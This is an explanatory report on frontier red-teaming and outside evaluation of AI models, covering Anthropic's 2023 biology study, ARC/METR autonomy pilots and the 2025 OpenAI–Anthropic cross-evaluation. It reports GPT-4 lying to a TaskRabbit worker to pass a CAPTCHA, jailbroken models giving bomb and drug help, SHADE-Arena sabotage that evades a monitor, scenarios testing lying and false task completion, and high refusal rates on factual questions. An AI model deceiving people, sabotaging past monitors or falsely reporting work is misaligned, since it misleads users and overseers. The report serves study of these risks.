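# Helping other labs and outside organisations test frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities

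## What is frontier red-teaming, and what does it take to do it?

Frontier red-teaming is expert testing of the most capable AI models. The testers act as adversaries and look for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The companies that train these models (frontier developers, or labs) do some of the testing with their own staff and some with outside specialists. In July 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published an account of its first project of this kind, which dealt with biological weapons. At the end, Anthropic offered to support other labs and new outside organisations that wanted to do the same work.

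### The terms

Red-teaming has an older use in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported its tests of GPT-4 in a system card appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card defines red-teaming broadly, as a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by people who think like an attacker. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4 in August 2022, and eventually had more than 50. One of them connected the model to a literature search, a molecule database and a tool that checks chemical catalogues, and got it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The drug was benign, but OpenAI noted that the same chain of tools could find substitutes for a dangerous compound.

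Red-teamers improvise, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation is a test that can be repeated in the same way on the same model and its successor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of a virology test with 322 questions, which PhD-level virologists wrote to test the practical knowledge needed in a virology laboratory. Improvising lets red-teamers adapt their attacks to the system they are testing, but it makes their work hard to reproduce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the result can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds there are and which tools the model can use. A team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little access or few resources.

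Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, so that a low score does not merely reflect poor testing. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, it left the base model, the version before any tuning to follow instructions, out of its analysis because its domain experts found it too hard to use effectively. If a nuclear specialist gets nonsense from a base model, the result may reflect the prompting more than the model's ability.

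Uplift is how much better or faster a person does a harmful task with the model than with other means. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* makes it a design principle that testers should measure the risk from AI as an improvement over existing resources. The GPT-4 red team made a rough comparison by putting a set of weapons-related questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They found that the model in some cases cut several hours from the research without a loss of accuracy. A proper uplift trial needs two groups of people. In early 2026, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave one group of novices access to several leading models and a similar group only internet search, then compared how they did on biosecurity tasks. Such comparisons are uncommon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that red-team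 exercises tend to stop once harmful text appears, and rarely establish what a motivated person could have done without the model.

Safeguards limit what the public can do with a model's abilities. They include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. OpenAI published answers from an early version of GPT-4 and the launch version side by side. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version began listing ways to do it and the launch version declined. The knowledge was presumably still in the launch version, so it matters a great deal which version a tester gets.

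### Anthropic's biology project of 2023

Anthropic's own account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), is short. Semafor reported in *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company had hired a biosecurity firm, Gryphon Scientific, for the expert work. Gryphon's executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, described that work to a Senate forum in December 2023, and his statement fills some of the gaps (Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*).

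The work started from threat models. Anthropic and the experts asked what kind of information is dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be before they mattered. Accuracy and frequency matter because an attacker needs many correct steps in a row, which one alarming paragraph from a chatbot does not supply. If an assistant had an 80% chance of getting each of ten independent steps right, it would have about an 11% chance of getting all ten right, though a user who could spot the errors would do better. Gryphon wrote a rubric of several dozen questions about the gaps in knowledge that hold people up along the whole path to a weapon.

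The testers had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. They used the model through a custom, secure interface, without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic ran on its public products. They still had to learn to "jailbreak" the model by wording requests so that it would not refuse them. The model was therefore probably only partly "unsafeguarded", with some of its refusal training still in place.

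The work took more than 150 expert hours over six months, which is about four weeks of full-time work for one person. Language models give different answers to the same question on different tries, so Gryphon asked each question at least ten times. The model made many mistakes and invented some answers, but it got almost every question right at least sometimes, and a few critical ones nearly always.

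Gryphon and the developers then ran a larger test on versions that simulated the models from several months or a year earlier. They asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that if his team had done the study a year earlier, it would probably have called the risk low.

Having virologists repeat such an exercise by hand for every new model would be expensive, and Anthropic said it aimed to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes the general method. Experts describe a threat and probe the model ad hoc, then standardise their prompts as they come to understand the problem. A language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations, which the developer can run in a fraction of the time manual testing would take.

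Anthropic concluded that its models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level, though infrequently in most of the areas it studied. Larger models did better, and Anthropic expected access to tools to help them further. It thought that, compared with internet access alone, a model without safeguards could speed up someone trying to misuse biology and let them do things they otherwise couldn't. Both effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and might become real risks in two to three years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told a Senate subcommittee much the same the day before the post came out (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps "incompletely and unreliably", and that a straightforward extrapolation had them filling in all the missing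 steps within two to three years if nobody took precautions. Anthropic also reported that changes in training reduced harmful answers and that filters made it harder to collect the many linked pieces of information an attacker needs, and it had put both into its public model.

Anthropic kept the evidence behind these conclusions private, calling the details highly sensitive. It published no questions, scores or list of the areas in which the model had done well. Amodei spoke to the senators at what he called a very coarse level of detail, and offered private briefings to any who wanted more. Outsiders in 2023 therefore had to take the company's and its contractor's word for the finding, though such secrecy is easy to defend when the subject is biological weapons.

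Both of them also admitted that the study tested what the model knew but not whether that knowledge gave anyone an advantage. Anthropic said it wanted to test this repeatedly in future by comparing the model with a search engine. Casagrande described a first attempt by the research organisation RAND, with Gryphon's help, in which teams planned an attack on paper. Teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side than teams with only the internet, but not on the science. He called this preliminary because few teams took part, and he could not tell whether the models made too many errors or the participants did not know how to use them. Anthropic's claim about uplift was therefore an informed judgement by people who had spent many hours with the model, rather than a measurement.

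These findings are about 2023 models and are long out of date. In one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the model's November 2026 system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for biological risk.

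### What a new group would need

For a group that wanted to repeat the project, the 150 hours would be the smallest requirement. The group would also need several things that money alone can't buy quickly.

Frontier red-teaming would need subject experts with hands-on experience. It takes someone who has done a laboratory procedure to see that one step in a model's answer about it is subtly wrong. One of Gryphon's staff had worked as a postdoctoral researcher on a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and could say from experience that the model was troubleshooting common problems at that level. Anthropic thought governments should be involved partly because much of the expertise on threats is already in national security communities.

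Those experts are seldom good at getting the most out of a language model, so the group also needs people who are. Anthropic asked for both kinds of people to work together with the models for a hundred hours or more. It was still giving similar advice in November 2026. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company recommended having measurement specialists decide how to sample and score the answers, while experts in the field say which risks are realistic and what a proper answer looks like.

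Red-teamers also need the right kind of access to the model. A group with an ordinary customer account tests the model and its safeguards together. If the model declines to help, the testers learn that the safeguards held against their attempts, but not much about what would happen if somebody got around them. Whether the safeguards hold may be exactly what they want to know, and Anthropic has had outside red-teamers use the standard product for some threats and special versions for others. But if a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) stay on the company's servers, only the developer can provide a special version, so a new group needs the developer's consent however skilled or well funded it is.

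The group must also be able to keep secrets. A good set of questions about where would-be attackers get stuck would show them what they need to learn, and the correct answers would help them even more. Anthropic wrote that this sort of red-teaming requires partnerships with trusted third parties and strong information security. A young organisation therefore needs secure machines, vetted staff and rules on who may read the results before it tests anything.

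The last requirement is computing power. Asking a few dozen questions ten times each costs almost nothing. Ten thousand repetitions cost much more, as do tests in which a model works through a long task with tools, or in which the evaluator first fine-tunes the model (trains it further on the task in question) to see what it could do at its best.

Anthropic knew in 2023 that few organisations had all of this. It wrote in its post that it was "particularly interested in supporting other groups", especially "labs or new third party evaluation organizations", and invited them to get in touch. It did not say whether support meant money, access to models or sharing its methods. It wanted the new organisations to run national security evaluations as impartial bodies working between companies, governments and other stakeholders, and to be able to protect sensitive information. Amodei had told the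 senators that it would be natural for third parties and government to take a lead. Meanwhile, Anthropic was briefing officials and other labs itself, and piloting a process for developers to report national security risks, and fixes for them, to one another.

### The pilots on GPT-4 and Claude

OpenAI gave an outside group, ARC Evals, early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could replicate autonomously, which means acquiring money and computing power, setting up copies of itself and keeping them running without human help. ARC Evals was then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, and has since become a separate organisation called METR.

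A chatbot on its own can only write text, so ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it execute code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a small sum of money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more money and spread. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a chosen person, setting up an open-source model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. In the best-known episode, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved (a puzzle websites use to keep bots out). When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points to ARC's fuller report, which describes heavy human help behind the exchange, although people have often retold it as something GPT-4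 did by itself.

ARC found the model ineffective at autonomous replication, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that the tests were limited. ARC could not fine-tune the model, and it tested earlier versions than the one OpenAI released. The released version was better in some of the areas that had limited the earlier ones, such as the length of text it could handle. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need tests on the final version, with ARC doing its own fine-tuning.

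Claude went through similar tests. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., December 2023) describes METR's methods and results at length. It reports on four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, which completed only the easiest of the 12 tasks they were given. The researchers considered the agents far from able to replicate on their own, but warned that better scaffolding or fine-tuning could raise the scores. This is another example of the elicitation problem, because a failed task is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the testers have not had the chance to try hard to draw it out.

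Amodei testified that Anthropic had submitted its models to independent evaluators. METR has rejected some observers' description of it as an auditor. It says nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its work consisted of informal pilots, or research collaborations, that provided no meaningful oversight. It had signed non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. There was no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release a model. The companies had given it computing credits and some non-public access, but not the access that a proper evaluation requires. METR wanted formal arrangements for third-party evaluators, with commitments on access, but had none with any developer when it wrote this.

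## Why would a developer want other groups to do this work?

Without formal arrangements, METR's access to models depended on what each company expected to gain from giving it. The gain is not obvious, because an outside evaluator may find something that delays a product, and a rival that gets help with testing may become a stronger competitor. Developers have still given several reasons for supporting the work, but only some of them explain why a company would want independent bodies that examine its competitors too, rather than just hiring consultants.

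### Knowledge the developer lacks

An AI company can hire virologists, as Anthropic did through Gryphon, but hiring won't give it knowledge that governments keep secret. In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), Anthropic argued that companies and universities could develop the vast majority of tests, but that only certain governments can test effectively for some national security questions, because these are classified. Hiring a former weapons scientist would not solve this, because the law would still forbid them to tell their new colleagues what they know.

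Two government bodies do much of this testing, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits them with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. Their testers attacked the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests, and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them and redesigned the system in response to one. This is Anthropic's own account of a partnership it wanted to continue, but the company has little reason to make up flaws in its own product.

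OpenAI also uses outsiders when a model can do something new. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), scientists helped the company judge how well its o1 models, an early family of reasoning models, could develop protocols for biological experiments.

All this is a good argument for buying expertise, but a developer can do that while keeping the results to itself and fixing only what it chooses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that people who work closely together can talk themselves out of their doubts, and that an outsider is less likely to share their assumptions. That is a reason for the tester to be independent of the team that built the model, but not for anyone else to learn the results.

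### Results that other people will believe

A developer that judges its own model also profits from releasing it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Outsiders can't easily tell a careful internal assessment from a hurried one, since both may end with the same statement that the risk is acceptable.

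Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to test its frontier models for dangerous capabilities and to release only those that pass. In a 2024 post, Anthropic called this kind of testing insufficient because it relies on the decisions of single private companies. It had earlier asked for more money for NIST, the US standards agency, in *An AI policy tool for today*, partly because it thought independent validation would increase public trust.

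Developers benefit financially from being trusted. Brundage and colleagues expect a company that passes a rigorous audit to find it easier to sell to governments and cautious businesses, to get insurance, and to show in court that it took reasonable care. Several of them work for METR and Apollo Research, evaluators that would get more work if audits became common, so they have an interest in the forecast. The forecast is also about audits much deeper than those that exist today.

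Outside testing can also reassure a developer's rivals. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied reviews in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own published safety rules. They note that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already released. If one developer suspects another of skipping tests, it has an excuse to skip its own. A credible report that the competitor did the tests would remove that excuse. Evaluators would have to examine both companies, so a developer that wants this benefit has to want outside testing across the industry.

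### What the Frontier Model Forum thinks outsiders are for

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body through which frontier developers share safety practice and fund research. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes the outside assessment practices that member companies use or have considered. It gives outsiders three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

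In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own work. They might rerun a test in which the model fell just short of a danger threshold, or ask whether a set of questions about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. They might also trace the developer's reasoning from the test results to the decision to release, looking for conclusions that go further than the data.

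In robustness work, outside groups use their own methods. METR has its own tasks for measuring how well models do AI research by themselves, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do. Red-teaming the safeguards is also robustness work. A conclusion is more likely to be right if several groups reach it by different methods.

In supplementation, outside groups lend the developer expertise or extra staff for its own tests. The Frontier Model Forum says this has less to do with evaluating safety claims. A developer that wants expertise has reason to use outside groups as consultants in this way, but one that wants credibility needs them to do confirmation or robustness work.

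The Forum is cautious about outside assessment, which it wants to complement internal work rather than replace it. It finds such assessment particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, but warns that few organisations can do the work well, that replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and that nobody has settled how to pay for it. In its account, developers involve assessors when, and as deeply as, is most likely to produce useful results, and give them only the information they need. Its list of what makes an assessment effective includes confidentiality agreements but no right for the assessor to publish, so a developer could follow this advice closely without the public learning what the assessor found.

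### A rival's untested model

Anthropic argued in 2024 that a developer can test its own models thoroughly and still have its business harmed by the misuse of a competitor's untested model. It said that if anyone's model directly enabled a serious misuse, people could come to significant harm, and governments would probably respond with "knee-jerk" rules for the whole sector that were both stifling and ineffective.

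Brundage and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example of how one failure can set back a whole industry, even when safer companies exist. They also cite the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, after which distrust spread from company to company. After a smaller failure, though, customers might simply move to the more careful competitor, which would gain from its rival's trouble. The argument is therefore strongest for disasters large enough to make governments act against everyone, which are the kind frontier red-teamers look for.

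It is less clear that helping rivals to test would prevent such a disaster. In its July 2023 post, Anthropic said it wanted to share what it learned about mitigations with "responsible industry developers", so that they could add safeguards to their own models. But responsible developers are the most likely to test anyway, and a developer that doesn't care about the risk can ignore a free test.

Supporting outside evaluators helps get some models tested that a developer would miss by testing only its own. In 2023, Anthropic was particularly worried that attackers could adapt small models from openly available weights. Anyone can download and test such a model without its developer's permission. But if a developer keeps its model on its own servers and doesn't want outside testing, an evaluator with a competitor's money and goodwill still won't get access unless a law or pressure from customers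 forces the developer to allow it.

Developers that test also have a commercial motive. Testing takes time and money, and as Brundage and colleagues note, a company that pays for it may fall behind one that makes the same safety claims without testing. A developer that already tests heavily would therefore like its competitors to bear the same cost. This may be fair and may make everyone safer, but a company that cared only about its market position would want the same thing.

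### Sharing the cost of a test

Much of the work in a dangerous-capability evaluation happens before anyone runs it, when experts write the questions, argue about the right answers and try the questions out on models. Another developer can then use the same test with much less work.

Suppose a test costs $1 million to build and is worth $300,000 to each of ten developers. A developer that builds it alone loses $700,000, so none of them does, even though the test would be worth $3 million to the ten together. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $100,000 and has a net gain of $200,000.

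| Developers that pay | Each payer's share | Each payer's gain or loss | Gain to a developer that uses it free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | −$700,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 | $333,333 | −$33,333 | $300,000 |
| 4 | $250,000 | +$50,000 | $300,000 |
| 9 | $111,111 | +$188,889 | $300,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | +$200,000 | none left |

The last column shows why developers may fail to pool their money even though they would all gain. If nine have agreed to pay, the tenth saves $100,000 by staying out. If every developer waits for the others, nobody builds the test. A group of exactly four can hold together, because if one left, the other three would each have to pay more than the test is worth to them and would give up. But those four would gain $50,000 each while their six competitors gained $300,000 each, so every developer would rather be one of the six.

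The group could keep the test from anyone who hadn't paid. That would protect the members' money but leave the rivals' models untested, which a developer worried about a disaster elsewhere wants to avoid. Suppose each rival that runs the test also saves the builder $100,000, because an accident that would hurt the whole industry becomes less likely. A lone builder that gives the test to all nine competitors then gains $900,000 on top of its own $300,000. The total of $1.2 million exceeds the $1 million cost, so it should build the test and give it away. Whether a real developer should do so depends on how much it fears its rivals' accidents, and nobody has a good figure for that.

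In a 2023 policy statement, Anthropic said it had released costly red-teaming material free to encourage a "race to the top" in safety, and that one dataset had been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. The download count shows that many people wanted the data, but not how many developers used it to make a model safer. Developers have also pooled money in the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* says the fund began with over $10 million, some of it from philanthropies, and that its main purpose was to support new evaluations. The Forum presented the fund as a way to fulfil promises its members had made at the White House in 2023, rather than as a way to save money.

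The saving is also smaller for some tests than for others. An automated set of questions is cheap to run again, but a trial that measures uplift needs new participants each time, so most of its cost recurs with every model. In its 2024 call for proposals, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, Anthropic said it hoped to run such trials regularly with thousands of people.

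Sharing can also spoil a test. Anthropic asked applicants for questions that its models had not seen in training, because a model that has seen the answers may only be remembering them. Each additional organisation that holds the questions is another place they could leak from. And if several developers rely on the same test and it fails to detect a danger, they will all miss it. But a shared test makes developers' results comparable, which separate private tests would not. Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) reported the company's complaint that without standard practice it is hard to compare the safety of different models objectively.

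### A hand in the rules

Developers expect governments to require outside testing, and those that start early can influence what the requirement looks like. In its 2023 policy comment *Charting a path to AI accountability*, Anthropic proposed making outside red-teaming a condition of releasing advanced models, and wanted good options for such testing to exist first. If the law required a test that no organisation could perform competently, developers would have to either hold back their models or settle for a bad test. In 2024 Anthropic again predicted a legal requirement, and argued that the way to find out what standards would work was to build a trial version of the testing system.

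A developer that helps outside testers may also influence later regulation. Brundage and colleagues argue that early customs about access and disclosure limit what formal oversight can realistically demand later. Anthropic has used its own customs in this way. In its comments on a draft report by California's AI working group, it wrote that many of the recommendations already reflected best practices it followed, and mentioned its third-party testing. A rule modelled on those practices would require little change from Anthropic but a good deal from some of its competitors.

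Critics call this regulatory capture, when a rule ends up serving the companies it was meant to restrain. Anthropic responded in 2024 that outside testing builds expertise independent of large companies, while industry-led consortia tend to favour expensive procedures that only large companies can afford. It also wanted mandatory tests to apply only to the largest systems. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on who designs the tests. Anthropic's 2024 call prioritised evaluations that measured the danger levels in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. If tests built around one company's categories became the standard, that company would have a head start even if an independent body ran them.

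By June 2026 Anthropic was proposing legislation that would make third-party tests compulsory and let governments block or reverse a release, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Asks Government Power to Block Risky AI and Mandate Independent Tests*, which summarises the proposal and an essay by Amodei. Developments Today's *Anthropic is shifting from transparency to enforcement* describes this as an admission that the kind of regulation the company had preferred was no longer enough. A company that only wanted good publicity could have asked for something less risky to itself, since a government with this power could use it against Claude. But the power would also apply to competitors, and would probably affect those least used to being examined the most.

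### Reasons to keep outsiders away

A developer also has reasons to refuse. An evaluator that sees a model before release learns roughly when the product will come out and what it can do. One that tests safeguards properly may learn how to defeat them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to get into the cloud storage of the bank Capital One. That is about a dozen incidents a year, but it is impossible to say how risky any one outsider was without knowing how many had access in those years. Homewood and colleagues think a reviewer would be unlikely to exploit what they saw.

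Attackers target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. A developer can limit the damage by keeping the model on its own servers and monitoring which files the evaluator opens, but these measures make the evaluation harder to carry out and give the developer more control over it.

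Time may matter more to a company in a race. Managers have to negotiate terms, lawyers have to check documents, and engineers have to answer questions while they are trying to finish a product. Some of this work is the same whatever the company's size, so it burdens small companies most. If the evaluator finds a real problem, the developer must either fix it, which takes more time, or release the model knowing about it.

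Releasing the model anyway can have legal consequences. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review may show that a company knew about a potential harm and did nothing, which could help to establish negligence in court. The legal protection that Brundage and colleagues list among the benefits of an audit, as noted above, therefore depends on the developer acting on the findings. A company that expects to ignore some findings has good reason not to ask for them.

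An outside evaluator can also be wrong. If it reports a danger that isn't there, the developer gets undeserved bad press and may find it hard to rebut the report without revealing secrets. An accurate report can hurt sales just as much, and a developer may find it hard to admit to itself whether it fears a false report or an accurate one.

### Buying a reputation

Sceptics think developers get the credit for outside testing while avoiding most of these risks. In their view, a company supports evaluators because doing so looks responsible, and because supplying the money and the models lets it choose who does the testing.

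Some of the trade press was doubtful when Anthropic offered grants for new evaluations in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) presented the programme as an attempt to prove that the company's models were the best in the industry. The call for proposals did ask for tests of advanced scientific ability, which customers care about, as well as tests for dangerous capabilities. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety* noted that although Anthropic talked about benefiting the whole field, it wasn't immediately clear how the company would share its findings.

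The more serious charge is that developers have too much control over outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they usually do it under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Evaluators depend on the company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Homewood and colleagues write that this is likely to make reviewers want to keep a large client, especially small reviewers, who get more of their income from that client. But they also note that companies tend to seek out reputable auditors, which gives auditors a reason to protect their reputations.

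Selective publication would be a problem even if every evaluator were honest. In another invented example, a competent evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If a developer hires one evaluator and must publish the report, a flawed model has a 30% chance of getting a clean one. If the developer hires four who work independently and publishes only the reports it likes, the chance of at least one clean report rises to about 76%. A reader who sees the clean report and doesn't know about the other three will trust the model far too much.

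Testing can still be valuable when a company supports it for the sake of its reputation. A company that wants to keep a good reputation for years needs an examiner people continue to believe, so it has a reason to choose a strict one. The sincere and sceptical readings can both be true of the same company, or of different people inside it, but they predict different behaviour, especially when a test goes badly.

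A developer that wants the truth known would agree before the test that the evaluator may publish whatever it finds, apart from details that would help an attacker or expose trade secrets. Deciding only after seeing the draft would suggest that the developer wants praise. The non-disclosure agreements in METR's early pilots fit that sceptical reading. The terms had improved by 2025 in at least one case, when METR published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic had given METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and METR tried to mark where its conclusions rested on evidence that readers could not see. Brundage and colleagues consider the review one of the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

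A developer gives up little by allowing publication of a report when it expects the findings to be mild. Allowing publication of one that reduced its sales or delayed a launch would be stronger evidence of good faith. It would also count in a developer's favour if it paid for tests on which its own models do badly, or supported evaluators that had never agreed to examine its products. Sceptics of a developer's motives would find it hard to explain why it would commission a second report from an evaluator whose first one had embarrassed it.

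## How have developers helped rival labs to test?

The most direct way a developer has helped a rival is by testing its models. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's released models, and both published their results on 27 August. Most of the tests examined what a model tends to do when given the opportunity, rather than whether it has dangerous capabilities. Developers have found tests of behaviour much easier to share than tests of dangerous capabilities.

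### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI tested the same two Claude models. Each company used the other's API, the interface that any paying programmer can use to send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests, but its models kept the refusals they had learned in training.

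*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. Anthropic's main tool was an "auditor", a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse. The researchers gave the auditor 250 prompts suggesting things to look for. The auditor then played the user, invented a setting with files and tools, and kept the conversation going for dozens of turns. Another copy of Claude scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model was being tested, and the researchers also read some of them.

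OpenAI's o3 did as well as the Claude models or better on most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially on misuse. When the auditor gave them standing instructions that encouraged cooperation, they gave detailed help with making drugs and improvised bombs or planning a terrorist attack, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were also the most likely to end up encouraging a simulated user who seemed delusional.

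The researchers were testing what the models were willing to try, and did not work out whether the bomb recipes would have worked. The nearest thing to a dangerous-capability evaluation was SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a second model noticing the harmful one. The Claude models succeeded at this sabotage significantly more often than OpenAI's, but a rival lab may get less out of a model than its maker would. Anthropic's software discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini most, and Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to problems of this kind. In other tests, the software made OpenAI's models write tool commands in an unfamiliar format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts.

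OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed an operator's instructions better than any of its own models when a user pushed against them. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions with web browsing switched off, whereas o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. OpenAI also used 13 scenarios, designed with Apollo Research, that tempted a model to lie or cheat. In one, the model was given an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

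The jailbreak scores could have unfairly embarrassed Anthropic if OpenAI had published them without checking the answers. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions from a version of the published StrongREJECT benchmark and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's researchers read the answers, they decided that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one test, a landlord who despised babies and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria such as income and rental history, and the grader marked this as a failure.

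Anthropic said OpenAI's findings gave it new evidence about robustness and instruction-following, and that testing unfamiliar models had shown it how to improve its own evaluations. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings mostly confirmed weaknesses it was already working on, though it valued the tests in areas it had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing. OpenAI also thought more standardised testing software would make another round easier. All the models had been released before the tests began, so the findings could not affect those release decisions. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time the findings were published.

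The two companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported on a possible second round, this time under a legally binding agreement. A Chinese-language summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, said that the companies and their lawyers had discussed API access to commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and that each side would promise not to keep the other's data. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* said the talks were continuing, but an article on an investment site, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), said the deal had fallen through at the contract stage.

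### A classifier for nuclear weapons

Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) addressed a dangerous capability but produced a safeguard rather than a test. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it.

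Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. Testing it was awkward because the NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

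In this preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. If its only errors were the harmful prompts it missed, then about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8% divided by 5.2%). That leaves around 80 benign prompts, which is too few to establish a very low rate of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of benign prompts would still have about a 20% chance of flagging none of the 80.

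The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real Claude traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was running.

Anthropic announced this work in August 2025 and said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, so that any developer could build something similar with the NNSA. Each developer would still need its own arrangement with the government. The Forum has since added a nuclear workstream to its website, but it isn't clear whether any other developer has built a similar classifier.

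Some critics doubt that the classifier protects against anything. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that what a model can do depends on its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. A model might still help by organising and explaining public information, the sort of help Anthropic's biology experts had worried about in 2023. The NNSA's red-teaming should have shown whether Claude could do this for nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's announcement of the classifier didn't include the findings.

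### Tools that anyone can use

Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and testers have to work with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials would reach more people. Anthropic had already published red-teaming data and was releasing SHADE-Arena and the scenarios it had used to test whether models would resort to blackmail.

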